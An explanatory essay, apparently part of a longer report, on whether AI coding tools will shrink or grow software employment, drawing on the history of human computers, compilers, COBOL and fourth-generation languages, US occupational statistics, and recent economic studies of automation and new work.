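If AI makes coding easy enough, people in other occupations might write their own software, an old hope that also inspired the programming language COBOL. A ward nurse who wants a program to plan shifts currently has to explain to a developer how a fair rota works, correct the first version and wait for the second. Describing the rota to an AI also takes effort, but the nurse can try a version within minutes and doesn't have to compete for a developer's time.

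Manthorpe doubts that many people will want to write their own programs, and he thinks developers overestimate how much everyone else wants to. In an interview with Phan Nay (2026), *Computers Came for Our Jobs Before. How Will AI?*, he points out that good accounting software has existed for years, yet people still pay accountants because they dread doing their own accounts. But his own history of secretaries provides a counterexample, since managers who had never typed took up typing within a few years.

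The difference is probably how easily people can see their mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. A manager can read a letter before sending it, but an error in a tax return may surface two years later, with a penalty. Phan Nay also mentions that Canadian accountants say AI-generated tax errors are overwhelming them. Some people evidently do try to manage without an accountant, and their errors create work for accountants.

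Software has both kinds of mistake. The nurse would notice if the program put one person on two wards at once, but might never notice if it let anyone on the internet read staff records. Specialists can most safely take over small programs whose faults are easy to see and do little harm, such as a chart or a calculator for one team. With programs that hold private data or that other systems depend on, the nurse is in a worse position than the engineer who took over drawing, because the engineer could already read a drawing.

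Product managers, who decide what a software product should do, are closer to the work. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, describes "spec-driven development", in which people write a detailed specification and AI agents derive the plan, the code and the tests from it. If this works well, whoever writes the specification has largely produced the software. But the agents check the program against the same document they built it from. If the specification for the rota program doesn't mention that two ward managers might edit the rota at the same time, the code may lose one manager's changes and still pass every test. An experienced developer would probably ask about this, because it is a common fault.

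The third possibility is that fewer engineers will do a broader job. Schieferdecker expects engineers to move from writing code to stating precisely what a system should do, designing its structure, setting quality goals and verifying the result. Congdon, who leads a software team, made the comparison with drafters in December 2025. He expects drafting-like work, turning another person's design into code, to shrink and become a cheaper skill. He now hands most coding to AI but still spends full days running infrastructure, tracing odd failures, reviewing code and writing designs. These are the views of a professor and a practitioner, and neither measured how the work is shifting across the industry.

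In a software firm, a senior developer has to explain a task and check the result whether a junior or an AI writes the code. If the AI takes minutes and the junior takes three days, the senior has little immediate reason to involve the junior. The senior then absorbs the junior's work, much as the engineer absorbed the drafter's. Unlike the engineering firm, the software firm may have given up its main way of producing senior developers.

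There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on software made by people outside software occupations. The large studies of AI coding tools follow people who were already developers, or firms' technical staff. The McKinsey survey mentioned earlier, on organisations that skipped software purchases because of coding agents, doesn't show whether developers or other staff built the replacements. The surge of new apps could come from first-time makers or from developers working faster. Job statistics miss software work done in other occupations, so researchers would have to survey people in all occupations about whether they make software, who else uses it and who checks it.

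Employers also have some choice, as they did with machine tools. A hospital could forbid nurses to run programs they have made, allow it without review, or allow it once a software engineer has reviewed the code. If its nurses make 100 small programs a year and each takes an engineer a day and a half to review carefully, the reviews would occupy one engineer for 150 days, most of a working year. Skipping review saves that salary, but the hospital may then have nobody who understands a program when it fails. Managers who took over typing learned to type, but a nurse can ask an AI for 100 programs without learning to read code, so the nurses are unlikely to understand the programs either.

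## What happened when earlier tools automated parts of programming?

Programmers have automated parts of their own work since the 1950s, and their occupation has grown enormously in that time. People who expect AI to create software jobs often rely on this history. It is a closer precedent than the automation of typing or drafting, but it is harder to interpret because computers became far cheaper in the same decades and official job titles kept changing.

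### The people called computers

The first workers to lose their core task to an electronic computer were people called computers, who calculated by hand. During the Second World War, the US Army recruited about 200 women to work out firing tables, which told gunners how to aim. The women calculated a shell's position at every tenth of a second of its flight (Light 1999, *When Computers Were Women*). One trajectory took between twenty minutes and several days, depending on the equipment. The Army graded the job as "subprofessional", although it involved differential equations and most of the women had been to college.

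Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania developed ENIAC, America's first electronic computer, to automate these calculations. In June 1945 the project's leaders picked six of the best human computers to set up problems on the machine, according to *Women Were First Computer Programmers* (Women's eNews, 2012). Many people now regard the six as the first programmers.

Six out of 200 is 3%, and much less is known about the other 194. The end of the war also makes their history hard to interpret. Many people expected employers to dismiss women once the men came home, and the Army presumably needed fewer new firing tables. A woman who stopped calculating in 1946 may have lost her job because the war ended rather than because of ENIAC.

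The evidence is a little better for the government's aeronautical laboratory at Langley, Virginia, where Dorothy Vaughan led a segregated department of Black women computers. The Computer History Museum's *Hidden Figures No Longer* notes that demand for human computers eventually fell, putting their jobs at risk. In 1958, when the laboratory became part of the new space agency, Vaughan and many of the others joined a division that worked with electronic computers. NASA reports that Vaughan became an expert programmer. But "many" is imprecise, and some of those who joined the division may never have programmed.

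The Langley women still seem to have done better than displaced telephone operators, few of whom found related work. One likely reason is that planning a calculation remained useful after machines took over the arithmetic. Senior human computers wrote "plans of computation", which broke a problem into steps for their colleagues to carry out. Electronic computers needed the same kind of plan in a different form, so people who could write one had more to offer than those who could only carry out the steps.

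Light also cites a government bulletin according to which young engineers in engineering firms had done such calculations before the war, as part of their training after college. Employers then gave the work to women with the new title of "engineering computer", partly because engineers felt that repetitive calculation wasted their education. Young engineers therefore lost this training task to another occupation before machines could take it over. The profession coped, perhaps because engineering schools already taught the mathematics.

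### What a compiler does

A computer carries out only simple instructions, such as copying a number or adding two numbers, and each instruction is itself a number. Early programmers wrote them one at a time, either as numbers or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. A compiler is a program that translates a more readable language into these instructions.

One of the first such languages was FORTRAN, which John Backus and his team at IBM developed in the 1950s for scientists and engineers. A line of FORTRAN might look like this:

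`PAY = HOURS * RATE + BONUS`

On an invented machine, the compiler could turn it into four instructions.

| Machine code | Assembly language | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 201 | LOAD HOURS | Fetches the number in memory cell 201 |
| 14 202 | MULTIPLY RATE | Multiplies it by the number in cell 202 |
| 12 203 | ADD BONUS | Adds the number in cell 203 |
| 20 204 | STORE PAY | Puts the result in cell 204 |

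The compiler chooses the memory cells, puts multiplication before addition, and orders the instructions. Someone doing this by hand could easily type 203 instead of 202 in the second instruction. The machine would then multiply the hours by the bonus without warning.

The programmer still has to know how the firm calculates pay. If overtime counts double, the compiler will faithfully translate a formula that underpays people. (A compiler also follows fixed rules, whereas an AI model may write different code each time it gets the same request.)

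### What people expected, and what compilers saved

Grace Hopper, who ran the automatic programming department at the computer maker UNIVAC, was the best-known advocate of compilers. In 1954 she described coding as slow, error-prone, and the first human operation that the computer would replace. She later wrote that automatic coding might someday replace coders, or free them to become programmers.

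The software engineer Vivek Haldar reports in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* that some managers and colleagues feared compilers would make programmers obsolete. Programmers also objected that compiled code would run slowly and that they would lose control over the machine. The concern about speed had some merit. As late as 1965, the computer maker Honeywell conceded in a briefing that a highly skilled assembly programmer could beat a compiler's output, but it questioned how many such people a typical computer department could find or needed.

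A program of 1,000 assembly instructions is usually said to have taken about 50 FORTRAN statements. Counting statements is a poor way to measure labour, because a FORTRAN statement takes more thought than a machine instruction. The ratio also depends on the program, and the pay formula replaces only four instructions. Even if coding became twenty times as fast, the rest of the work would remain. In the earlier example of software that takes 100 hours, 40 of them for coding, the total would fall to 62 hours, close to the 64 hours in the AI version.

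Haldar also cites a 1958 survey in which the FORTRAN compiler had generated over half of the code running on IBM computers. Programmers kept their jobs even though a machine was, in one sense, already producing most of the code about a year after FORTRAN's release. The share of code that machines write was a poor guide to employment then, and still is. Programmers did lose practice in writing machine code, and few today could write a payroll program in it. Losing that skill rarely matters because they can read, test and correct the program in the language they wrote it in.

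### Were coders and programmers different people?

There is very little evidence that coders and programmers were separate occupations, although a common version of programming's history says they were. In that version, a programmer planned the solution and a lower-paid coder turned the plan into machine instructions. The compiler then eliminated coders, while programmers rose. If that were true, it would be a close precedent for AI taking over coding and leaving design to people.

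The idea of separating them came from hand calculation. Herman Goldstine, who had directed the training of the Army's human computers, wrote an influential report on programming with the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s. They divided the work into four stages:

1. choose the mathematical method;
2. draw a flow diagram of the steps;
3. write the instructions for each box in the diagram;
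4. assign memory cells and convert everything to binary numbers.

The split between planning and coding resembled the Army's system, in which mathematicians chose the method and human computers followed steps listed on printed sheets. The split did sometimes work on electronic machines. Klara von Neumann, for example, coded simulations for ENIAC from flow diagrams.

Most employers nevertheless gave both activities to the same person. UNIVAC planned separate jobs in 1949, but by the time its first computer was ready in 1951, a company representative told a customer that it did not distinguish between programmers and coders. At a 1954 summer conference at MIT, only 8 of more than 50 participants reported making the distinction in their groups, and only Douglas Aircraft kept to it strictly. The Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing in 1959, and none of them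 was a coder in this sense. (It did list a "coding clerk", who converted information from reports into codes for the machine.)

The word "coder" was also rare. Trade magazines of the 1950s normally mentioned human coders three or four times a year. In 1955 the word appeared 28 times in three articles, all by Hopper and her team, who were promoting the software that would replace coders. Hopper admitted that nobody had ever clearly separated the jobs of coder and programmer, and thought "coder" had probably begun as a pay grade between trainee and programmer.

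Compilers mostly automated a task within programmers' own jobs, so there was no large group of coders to displace. The six ENIAC women fit this pattern too, because they did what people now call programming, although their contemporaries called them coders or, in Light's account, operators. Some people may still have spent the whole day coding, even without a separate job title for it. Hopper's remark about pay grades suggests that trainees may well have done more coding than their seniors.

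### Programming without programmers

Later tools came with the bolder promise that non-programmers could create software themselves. *Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* (2026), an essay by a computer science teacher, traces this promise from 1959 to the present.

A committee designed the business language COBOL in 1959 and 1960 because its members agreed that more people should be able to program. They wanted it to use as much English as possible and to suit inexperienced programmers, even if that made it less powerful. A COBOL program contains lines such as `MOVE AMOUNT TO TOTAL`. Like FORTRAN, COBOL automated the choice of machine instructions and memory cells.

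Some supporters of COBOL hoped that managers would read programs written in it and perhaps write their own. Managers did not take up programming, but, as Haldar describes, companies found they could train people without a technical background to write useful COBOL in a few months. The language made it easier to become a programmer, but programmers were still needed. In Autor and Thompson's terms, it removed some of the expert work, so more people could qualify. Employers also came to value different skills. One manager said in 1963 that with COBOL he looked for people who understood the business and could structure a program clearly.

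The next wave was the fourth-generation languages, a term that the computing consultant James Martin popularised in a 1981 book called *Application Development Without Programmers*. With these languages, the user describes the result and the software works out how to produce it. A modern example is a request to a database in the language SQL:

`SELECT NAME FROM CUSTOMERS WHERE BALANCE > 1000`

In COBOL, a programmer had to write instructions to open the file, read each customer's record, compare the balance, print the name and stop at the end. An SQL user leaves these steps to the database. In the same year, a small British company released The Last One, which generated a program from the choices users made in menus. Its creator chose the name because it was meant to be the last program a human would need to write.

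The tools that lasted from this wave were SQL, spreadsheets and report builders, and different people adopted them. SQL became a standard tool for programmers and data analysts. Accountants, managers and almost everyone else in an office took up spreadsheets. An accountant who builds a spreadsheet to calculate loan repayments is doing work that once required a programmer. Employment figures don't capture this work, just as they don't capture the typing that managers do.

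In the 1980s, many large companies bought computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which were aimed at the work before coding. An analyst drew diagrams of a system's data and the steps for processing it. The tool checked whether the diagrams were consistent, and some versions generated code from them. The diagrams had to be detailed enough for a machine to follow, and drawing them took training, so the users were mostly analysts and developers. Researchers at MIT began developing the Programmer's Apprentice in the mid-1970s. They designed it as an assistant that would handle routine details while a person made the main decisions and checked the assistant's work.

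Predictions of decline could discourage students from entering the field. In 1987 the Israeli newspaper *Maariv* called programming a profession with no future. It quoted a specialist saying that fourth-generation languages and program generators halved development time, and that fewer American students were choosing computer science because demand for programmers was shrinking. A student put off by this prediction would have missed the boom of the 1990s. *Enumerating full-time programmers* had given educators a similar warning earlier. It estimated that there were only 180,000 programmers in 1973 and recommended asking whether the many courses for training them were justified.

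### What the official figures show

The US government had only patchy figures on computer workers until the 1970s. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974) estimated that 765,000 people worked in computer occupations in 1970, more than four times as many as a decade earlier. Only 176,000 were programmers, and about 100,000 were systems analysts, who worked out what a computer system should do. The largest group was 300,000 keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards. Critchlow and colleagues expected terminals to reduce their number to 235,000 by 1980. They forecast 250,000 programmers by the same year, and thought easier programming languages and ready-made programs would slow the growth in demand for programmers.

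The number of programmers then grew far beyond that forecast, to about 700,000 in 1990. From that year, statisticians counted software developers separately from programmers, and in 2000 they called the developers software engineers. The table combines three kinds of data, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| Source of the figures | Year | Programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, using the categories of 2000 | 1990 | 707,000 | 244,000 |
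| Census | 2000 | 663,000 | 719,000 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 |
| Household survey, full-time employees | 2025 | 352,000 | series ended in 2019 |
| Household survey, everyone in work | 2025 | 381,000 | 2,254,000 |
| Employer survey | 2000 | 531,000 | 639,000 |
| Employer survey | 2025 | 92,000 | 1,688,000 |

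The census figures come from the Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data*. The figures for full-time employees come from FRED. The 2025 figures for everyone in work come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, with the unemployed subtracted. The employer figures come from *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

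These figures confirm a popular comparison, also made in the essay on "no more programmers". In 2000, there were about 700,000 full-time programmers and about the same number of full-time developers. By 2019, there were 425,000 programmers and 1.71 million developers. The essay concludes that the job of turning a finished design into code is disappearing, while the job of deciding what to build has grown. That conclusion depends on how well the two job titles separate these kinds of work.

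### How much of the shift is a change of label?

The Census Bureau had three categories for computer occupations in 1970 and twelve by 2010. *How many programmers are there?*, a post on the blog of a book about the history of programming, suggests that some of the programmers who disappeared from the count after 2000 had been moved to other categories.

The Census Bureau's comparison removes much of this problem for the 1990s, because it estimates how many people in 1990 would have fallen into each of the 2000 categories. By this estimate, the number of programmers fell by 6% over the decade while the number of software engineers nearly tripled. So the shift towards developers had begun before 2000, and the new categories did not create it. But the method can't correct for people who changed their title without changing their work, as some may have done because "software engineer" sounds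 more impressive than "programmer".

Relabelling can account for only part of the growth in developers. In the household survey, the number of full-time programmers fell by 264,000 between 2000 and 2019, while the number of developers rose by about a million. Even if all 264,000 had just been relabelled as developers, roughly three-quarters of the growth in developers would remain. The same calculation for the employer survey, from 2000 to 2025, leaves 58%. Some systems analysts may also have been relabelled as developers, which would lower both shares. Relabelling between programmers and developers doesn't change their combined total, which grew by just over half in both surveys, although the periods differ.

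The decline in the number of programmers is much less certain. In 2025 the household survey found about four times as many programmers as the employer survey did. Self-employment can't explain the gap, since 352,000 of the programmers in the household survey were full-time employees. Evidently many people call themselves programmers while their employers report them under another title, so it's hard to know whether the number of programmers has fallen by half since 2000, as the household survey indicates, or by 83%, as the employer survey shows.

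The official job descriptions don't fit the numbers either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, developers usually leave the code to programmers, though some write it themselves. Yet the employer survey has 18 developers for every programmer. If programmers wrote most of the code, each would have to keep up with the designs of 18 people, so most developers must have been writing their own code, at least until AI tools arrived. As with the coders of the 1950s, statisticians have separated two activities that usually belong to one job, so the figures can't show that people moved from coding to design.

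Pay suggests that the titles still reflect a real difference between the jobs. In 2000 the median software engineer earned about 20% more per hour than the median programmer, and by 2025 the median developer earned 35% more. Developers may do more expert work, but the gap would also have widened if employers had given the better-paid programmers the new title and left the rest with the old one.

### Did the tools create the jobs?

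Haldar argues that high-level languages greatly increased demand for programmers rather than eliminating their jobs. Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM, takes a similar view of AI in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*. He recalls that developers also feared becoming obsolete when compilers arrived, and tells today's developers that "your tools are changing, but your problems are not."

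Programming jobs grew while tools automated much of coding, but the tools may not have caused the growth. Hardware prices fell throughout the period, and every new computer was another place to run software. Critchlow and colleagues reported in 1974 that hardware prices would keep falling and that computer jobs in hospitals and education would grow rapidly as new uses emerged. The Census Bureau's *Occupations in Information Technology* links the later growth to the personal computer, whose annual sales rose from 40,000 in 1976 to over 6 million in 1984. The number of people working in computer occupations rose from 450,000 in 1970 to 4.6 million in 2014.

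An invented example shows how misleading the combined result can be. A payroll system requires a $100,000 computer and $50,000 of programming, and demand for such systems has an elasticity of 2. A new language then halves the programming each system needs, and the price of the computer falls by 80%. Systems sold and total programming work are both indexed to 100 before these changes.

| | Cost of a system | Systems sold | Total programming work |
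|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $150,000 | 100 | 100 |
| New language only | $125,000 | 144 | 72 |
| Cheaper computer only | $70,000 | 459 | 459 |
| Both | $45,000 | 1,111 | 556 |

By itself, the language reduces programmers' work by 28%, even though demand is elastic. Programming is only a third of the system's cost, so halving it makes the system 17% cheaper. Once computers are cheap, the same language increases programmers' work by 21%, from 459 to 556. A historian who compared only the first and last rows would see work grow more than fivefold and might attribute all of that growth to the language.

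Separating the effect of the new languages from that of cheaper computers would require comparing employers that had equally cheap computers but did not all have the languages. Few such comparisons are possible, because FORTRAN and COBOL spread along with the machines that ran them. The claim that each new tool increased employment therefore has much weaker support than the findings on telephone operators, whose work was automated at different times in different cities.

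Demand for software can also fall without any new tool. The essay on "no more programmers" describes uninterrupted growth in the number of people who program. In the household survey, however, the total number of full-time programmers and developers fell by 15% between 2000 and 2003 and didn't pass its 2000 level until 2008. The collapse of the internet boom, and perhaps the movement of work abroad, explains the drop better than any change in how people wrote code.

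The payroll example is in one way more encouraging for AI than for FORTRAN, because labour is now the main cost of most software. A tool that saves labour can therefore cut the price by more than FORTRAN could when computers were expensive. But cheap hardware also created demand for new kinds of software by putting computers into homes, cars and pockets. AI coding tools don't add new devices, so more of the new demand would have to come from lower software prices.

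## What do the records of all occupations show together?

Optimists cite programming because the occupation grew, and pessimists cite telephone operators because that occupation nearly vanished. Cases chosen for their outcome can't show how common each outcome is. Suppose machines take over part of the work in 200 occupations, and employment in them changes by anything from −90% to +90%, averaging −5%. A writer who describes only the ten that grew most, or only the ten that shrank most, can get every fact right and still mislead readers about the other occupations.

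Optimists and pessimists about automation can each cite occupations that support their view. Optimists cite weavers and bank tellers, and *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) adds cashiers and paralegals. Barcode scanners cut checkout times by 18 to 19%, and software took over much of the searching through legal documents, but both occupations grew. Pessimists can cite typesetters and lift operators.

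The choice of dates matters too. Bessen reported in 2016 that full-time-equivalent teller jobs had grown by 2% a year since 2000, and suggested that the cash machine might be a typical case rather than an exception. By Oks's count, the number of full-time tellers fell by 29% in the six years to 2016.

### One occupation out of 271

Checking a complete list of occupations avoids this kind of selection. Bessen traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and found only one that had disappeared largely because of automation, the elevator operator. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports that another 32 disappeared for lack of demand and five because their technology became obsolete. Bessen's examples are boarding-house keepers for the first group and telegraph operators for the second. The finding spread widely, usually with the total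 rounded to 270, as in Quartz. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* presents it as grounds for optimism about AI.

The count is good evidence against predictions that machines will soon do everything in an occupation. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning specialists, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and loan officers. Three years later, Bessen noted that none of the 37 had been fully automated.

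But the count covers surviving titles, and a title can survive with very few workers. The result could have been the same if each of the other occupations had lost 95% of its workers. Telephone operators survive as an occupation, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics listed 46,420 of them in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* and counted 4,630 in May 2020, a fall of 90% in an occupation that had already lost most of its jobs. People also still work as farmers, labourers and private household workers, the three occupations that lost the most jobs between 1910 and 2000 according to *Occupational changes during the 20th century* (Wyatt and Hecker, 2006).

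The result also depends on what counts as automation. If the count included occupations lost to newer technology, such as telegraph operators, it would be six instead of one. Bessen also excludes self-service, such as airline kiosks where travellers do the ticket agent's work. Passengers who press a lift's buttons do part of the operator's work too, so even lift operators, the one case counted, are debatable.

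### Two centuries of patents

Studies of employment across many occupations address the question more directly. Bessen's paper includes a study covering 1980 to 2013, which uses the share of workers with computers as a rough measure of automation. An occupation's own computer use, at the average level, was associated with extra employment growth of about 1.7% a year. But occupations grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, and the net effect was only 0.45% a year. The measure also misses the most complete automation, because when a computerised exchange replaces an operator, no worker remains to be counted as a computer user.

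Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, measured automation from the text of patents instead. Their method has four steps:

1. An AI model summarises the invention in each US patent from 1836 to 2024.
2. Another model searches the web and lists the tasks of each census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 per occupation.
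3. Software compares the meaning of every patent with every task, and links the pairs whose similarity is in the top 5%.
4. A task's exposure is the share of a period's patents linked to it.

Each occupation then gets two scores. Mean exposure is the average over its tasks, and concentration is how much exposure varies between them. Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. Every task in the first has an exposure of 0.3, while the second has three tasks with an exposure of 1 and seven with an exposure of 0. Both means are 0.3, but the variance is 0 in the first and 0.21 in the second. Schmidt and colleagues expect the second occupation to do better, because its workers can use the time saved on the three exposed tasks to do more of the other seven.

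The records fit that expectation. Employment grew 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade in occupations whose mean exposure was one standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) Among occupations with the same mean exposure, employment grew 6 to 7 points more in those whose exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated. Employment also grew faster in industries where patenting was accelerating, which suggests that new products and lower costs created work. The results are similar for 1910–1970 and 1960–2020, but between 1880 and 1920 neither mean exposure nor concentration had a clear relationship with employment.

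These averages are a poor guide to any single occupation. The two scores together account for only about 2% of the differences in ten-year growth. This may be partly because the text matching is crude. It sensibly links the refrigerator to ice dealers, but it links a part for cotton-picking machines to textile weavers, who didn't pick cotton.

In a comment published with the paper, the economist Christina Patterson questions what concentration means. When she asked an AI model for the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s, it listed twelve, including plugging in cords and watching for lights. Most were parts of one task, connecting calls, which the model estimated made up roughly 80% of the job. Schmidt and colleagues give every listed task equal weight, so exposure may look concentrated mainly when a technology affects minor tasks and misses the core one. Their result could mean that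 occupations do well when technology doesn't affect the core task, even if workers never move to other tasks. Schmidt replied that important tasks appear more often in a detailed list and so get extra weight.

The two interpretations have opposite implications for software. If AI does 3 of Google engineers' 30 critical tasks, its effect is highly concentrated, so under the first interpretation the engineers should do fairly well. But coding is their core task, so under Patterson's interpretation the historical result gives little reason to expect that.

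Schmidt and colleagues also estimated how much technology contributed to the growth of different kinds of occupation. The table shows gaps in annual growth between 1910 and 2020, in percentage points. Middle-skill jobs here are those in production, transport and construction.

| Comparison | Actual gap | Gap predicted from technology |
|---|---|---|
| Most educated fifth of jobs over least educated fifth | 3.1 | 1.1 |
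| High-skill jobs over middle-skill jobs | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Low-skill services over middle-skill jobs | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Most female fifth of jobs over least female fifth | 1.6 | 0.8 |

All of these findings compare occupations with one another, so they can't show whether technology raised or lowered the total number of jobs. The advantage of mental work weakened over time. Occupations grew faster between 1910 and 1970 if new technology affected their cognitive tasks, such as calculation and analysis, but such occupations grew more slowly between 1960 and 2020.

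### The Brookings scenarios for AI

Schmidt and colleagues then used their model to project the next ten years. They assume that AI can fully take on cognitive tasks that require less than a year of experience, and that tasks requiring one to five years are half as exposed. They also assume that AI gets 14% cheaper each year, as computers did between 1984 and 2015.

The trends of the twentieth century then partly reverse. Compared with middle-skill jobs, demand falls by 0.29% a year for professionals and sales staff, 0.59% for managers and 0.85% for clerks and technicians. With a different published measure of which tasks AI can do, the fall for professionals and sales staff is 0.82% a year, which makes their relative loss over a decade about 8% instead of 3%.

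For software, the assumptions look too cautious. Professional coding usually takes more than a year to learn, so the main version counts it as at most half exposed, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. William Kerr, another economist who commented on the paper, objects that the scenarios treat AI as purely cognitive. Companies are also investing heavily in AI for robots and vehicles, which could affect the manual jobs that do best in the projections.

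### What exposed workers lost

Employment in an occupation can fall without anybody losing a job if fewer young people enter it. Schmidt and colleagues tested this by following age groups from one census to the next. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced the number of new entrants by 9 percentage points over ten years. Among people already of working age, it reduced the number aged 46 to 65 by 11 points and the number aged 26 to 45 by 7, with no clear effect on those aged 16 to 25. Older incumbents therefore seem to have lost at least as much as new entrants. The evidence for an age difference among incumbents is weaker than these figures suggest, because the ten-year losses of the oldest and youngest are statistically indistinguishable once the calculation includes concentration.

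These are still counts of groups, so they don't distinguish workers who left for better jobs from those who were dismissed. Kerr cites a Swedish study by Per-Anders Edin and colleagues that followed individuals from 1986 to 2013. It compared people whose occupations later shrank by at least a quarter with similar people who had started on the same earnings. Those in shrinking occupations spent 2.1% less time in work, or about seven months over the period, and earned 5% less in total. Those who had been among the lowest paid in their occupation earned about 10% less.

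More than half of the average loss therefore came from lower pay while people were working. The study covers occupations that declined for any reason, so it doesn't isolate the effect of automation. Still, it suggests that most workers adapt to a decline spread over decades, though how much they lose depends heavily on where they started.

### New job titles

If occupations keep shrinking, other work must appear for total employment to hold up. The best-known measure of this new work comes from Autor and colleagues, who compared census lists of job titles over eight decades. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports their estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the share was 74%.

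The 60% built up over 78 years, and not all of it was a response to machines. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* gives the example of "conference planner", a title from 1990 that came from changing tastes and incomes. It also reports a more recent estimate by Autor and colleagues that 18% of workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970.

Shorter periods are harder to measure. In Autor and colleagues' data, job titles added during the 1980s made up 3.8% of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin used different baseline lists and got 8.2% and 4.4%, so new work was slowing down by his figures but speeding up by theirs.

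Esposito and Zhang compared new work with losses from 1990 to 2018. By 2018, newly added job titles accounted for the equivalent of 32.4 million full-time jobs. Occupations that lagged behind total employment growth had 29.6 million fewer jobs than if they had kept pace. New work roughly matched these losses, but the comparison doesn't show that automation caused either.

The new work often went to different people. According to the MIT Stone Center, workers under 30 were the most likely to hold new jobs and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. New jobs also paid similar workers more than existing jobs did, especially when the new work came from technology. This premium shrank as more people learned the skills. The 60% figure is therefore good evidence of reinstatement somewhere in the economy, but much weaker evidence that displaced workers will get the new jobs.

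### Losses in old firms, hiring in new ones

Even when new work replaces lost work, it may come too late for the people who need it. Esposito and Zhang argue that job losses show up first, in existing firms, while hiring by new firms takes years to build up. Both work at micro1, which supplies AI developers with human experts to help train their models, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University. Their employer therefore has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates new work, and they mention AI training as work that payroll statistics miss.

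Their historical data cover American firms from 1978 to 1998, when computers spread through offices. Firms that existed before 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs, while firms founded in 1978 or later came to employ 45.7 million people, 42% of all employees. This doesn't show that computers caused either change, because a new firm starts with no employees and so in its first year can only add jobs, and some old firms close in every period.

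A comparison of 84 industries is more informative. Esposito and Zhang measured each industry's exposure to automation by how strongly automation patents of the 1980s matched its occupations. The table shows how employment differed in an industry with one standard deviation more exposure, in percentage points of the industry's 1978 employment. The brackets give approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the published standard errors.

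| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that existed before 1977 | −5.0 (−8.6 to −1.3) | −9.4 (−22 to +4) |
| Firms founded in 1977 or later | +0.8 (−1.7 to +3.4) | +5.9 (−8 to +20) |

The early losses in old firms are statistically clear, but the data on later growth in new firms are compatible with a large gain, no gain or a moderate loss. Esposito and Zhang call this part of the pattern suggestive. The early losses may also have other causes, because 1982 was a recession year and some of the patents date from after that year.

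They also simulated AI's effect on the whole economy. In their model, AI becomes 50% more efficient, and starting a new project takes founders 25% less effort. Firms can cut labour at once, but they need time to find customers for extra output. If the improvement is sudden, paid hours immediately fall by 4.6% and recover after about three years. If the efficiency gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23% and recover after just under seven years.

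A simpler example shows why the speed of automation matters. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed to make a product by 10%. Customers will eventually buy enough extra to restore the lost hours, but each year the added sales restore only a fifth of the hours still missing. Hours fall by 10% if the whole saving comes at once, but never by more than 5% if it comes in equal steps over ten years, because sales grow between steps.

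The quarter of a percent in the simulation depends on favourable assumptions. The efficiency gain comes gradually, but founders' effort falls by the full amount on the first day, so new projects get help before most of the job losses occur. The simulated AI is also fairly weak, saving less than 5% of existing hours even in the sudden case, whereas AI saved 36 hours in the earlier example of software that took 100. A small national fall can also mean a large loss for one occupation. If a fall of 0.23% in the country's hours came entirely from an occupation with 2% of those hours, that occupation would lose more than a tenth of its work.

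Esposito and Zhang looked for the same pattern in job data up to March 2026. Of 72 industries, those more exposed to language models did not clearly lose more jobs at existing workplaces or hire more at new ones. Their gradual scenario predicts this result, but they acknowledge that it would also be expected if AI had had no effect on payrolls.

### Is AI faster and broader?

People usually had decades to adjust to past technologies. In the patent data, the effect of an invention on employment kept growing for about fifty years. The barcode was patented in 1952 but took several more decades to change shops, and telephone companies took most of a century to replace their operators. Over such periods, much of the job loss happens as workers retire or change careers.

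AI is spreading faster than computers did. Esposito and Zhang report that 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. Computers took sixteen years from the first mass-market models to reach that level. Esposito and Zhang say AI took seven years, counting from the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in February 2019. It took three and a half years counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In their simulations, an efficiency gain that spreads over two years can reduce total hours by 1.1 to 1.9%, several times the loss when the gain spreads over seven years.

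Workers can use AI without their firms changing deeply, and only 24% of American businesses with employees used AI in October 2026. But software is well ahead of the average. Anthropic went from writing little of its code with Claude to writing most of it that way in about fifteen months. The sudden scenario may therefore fit software teams better, even if the gradual one describes the economy.

Breadth could matter more than speed. People did the new work of the past partly because machines couldn't. If AI can learn a new task soon after it appears, displacement could continue at the old rate while reinstatement slows. The figures for 1990 to 2018 show how little room there may be. New titles provided 32.4 million jobs, against relative losses of 29.6 million, so if machines had done just 9% of the new work, it would no longer have covered the losses. (The margin is far wider if one counts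 only the 11.1 million jobs by which occupations actually shrank. Machines would then have had to do about two-thirds of the new work.)

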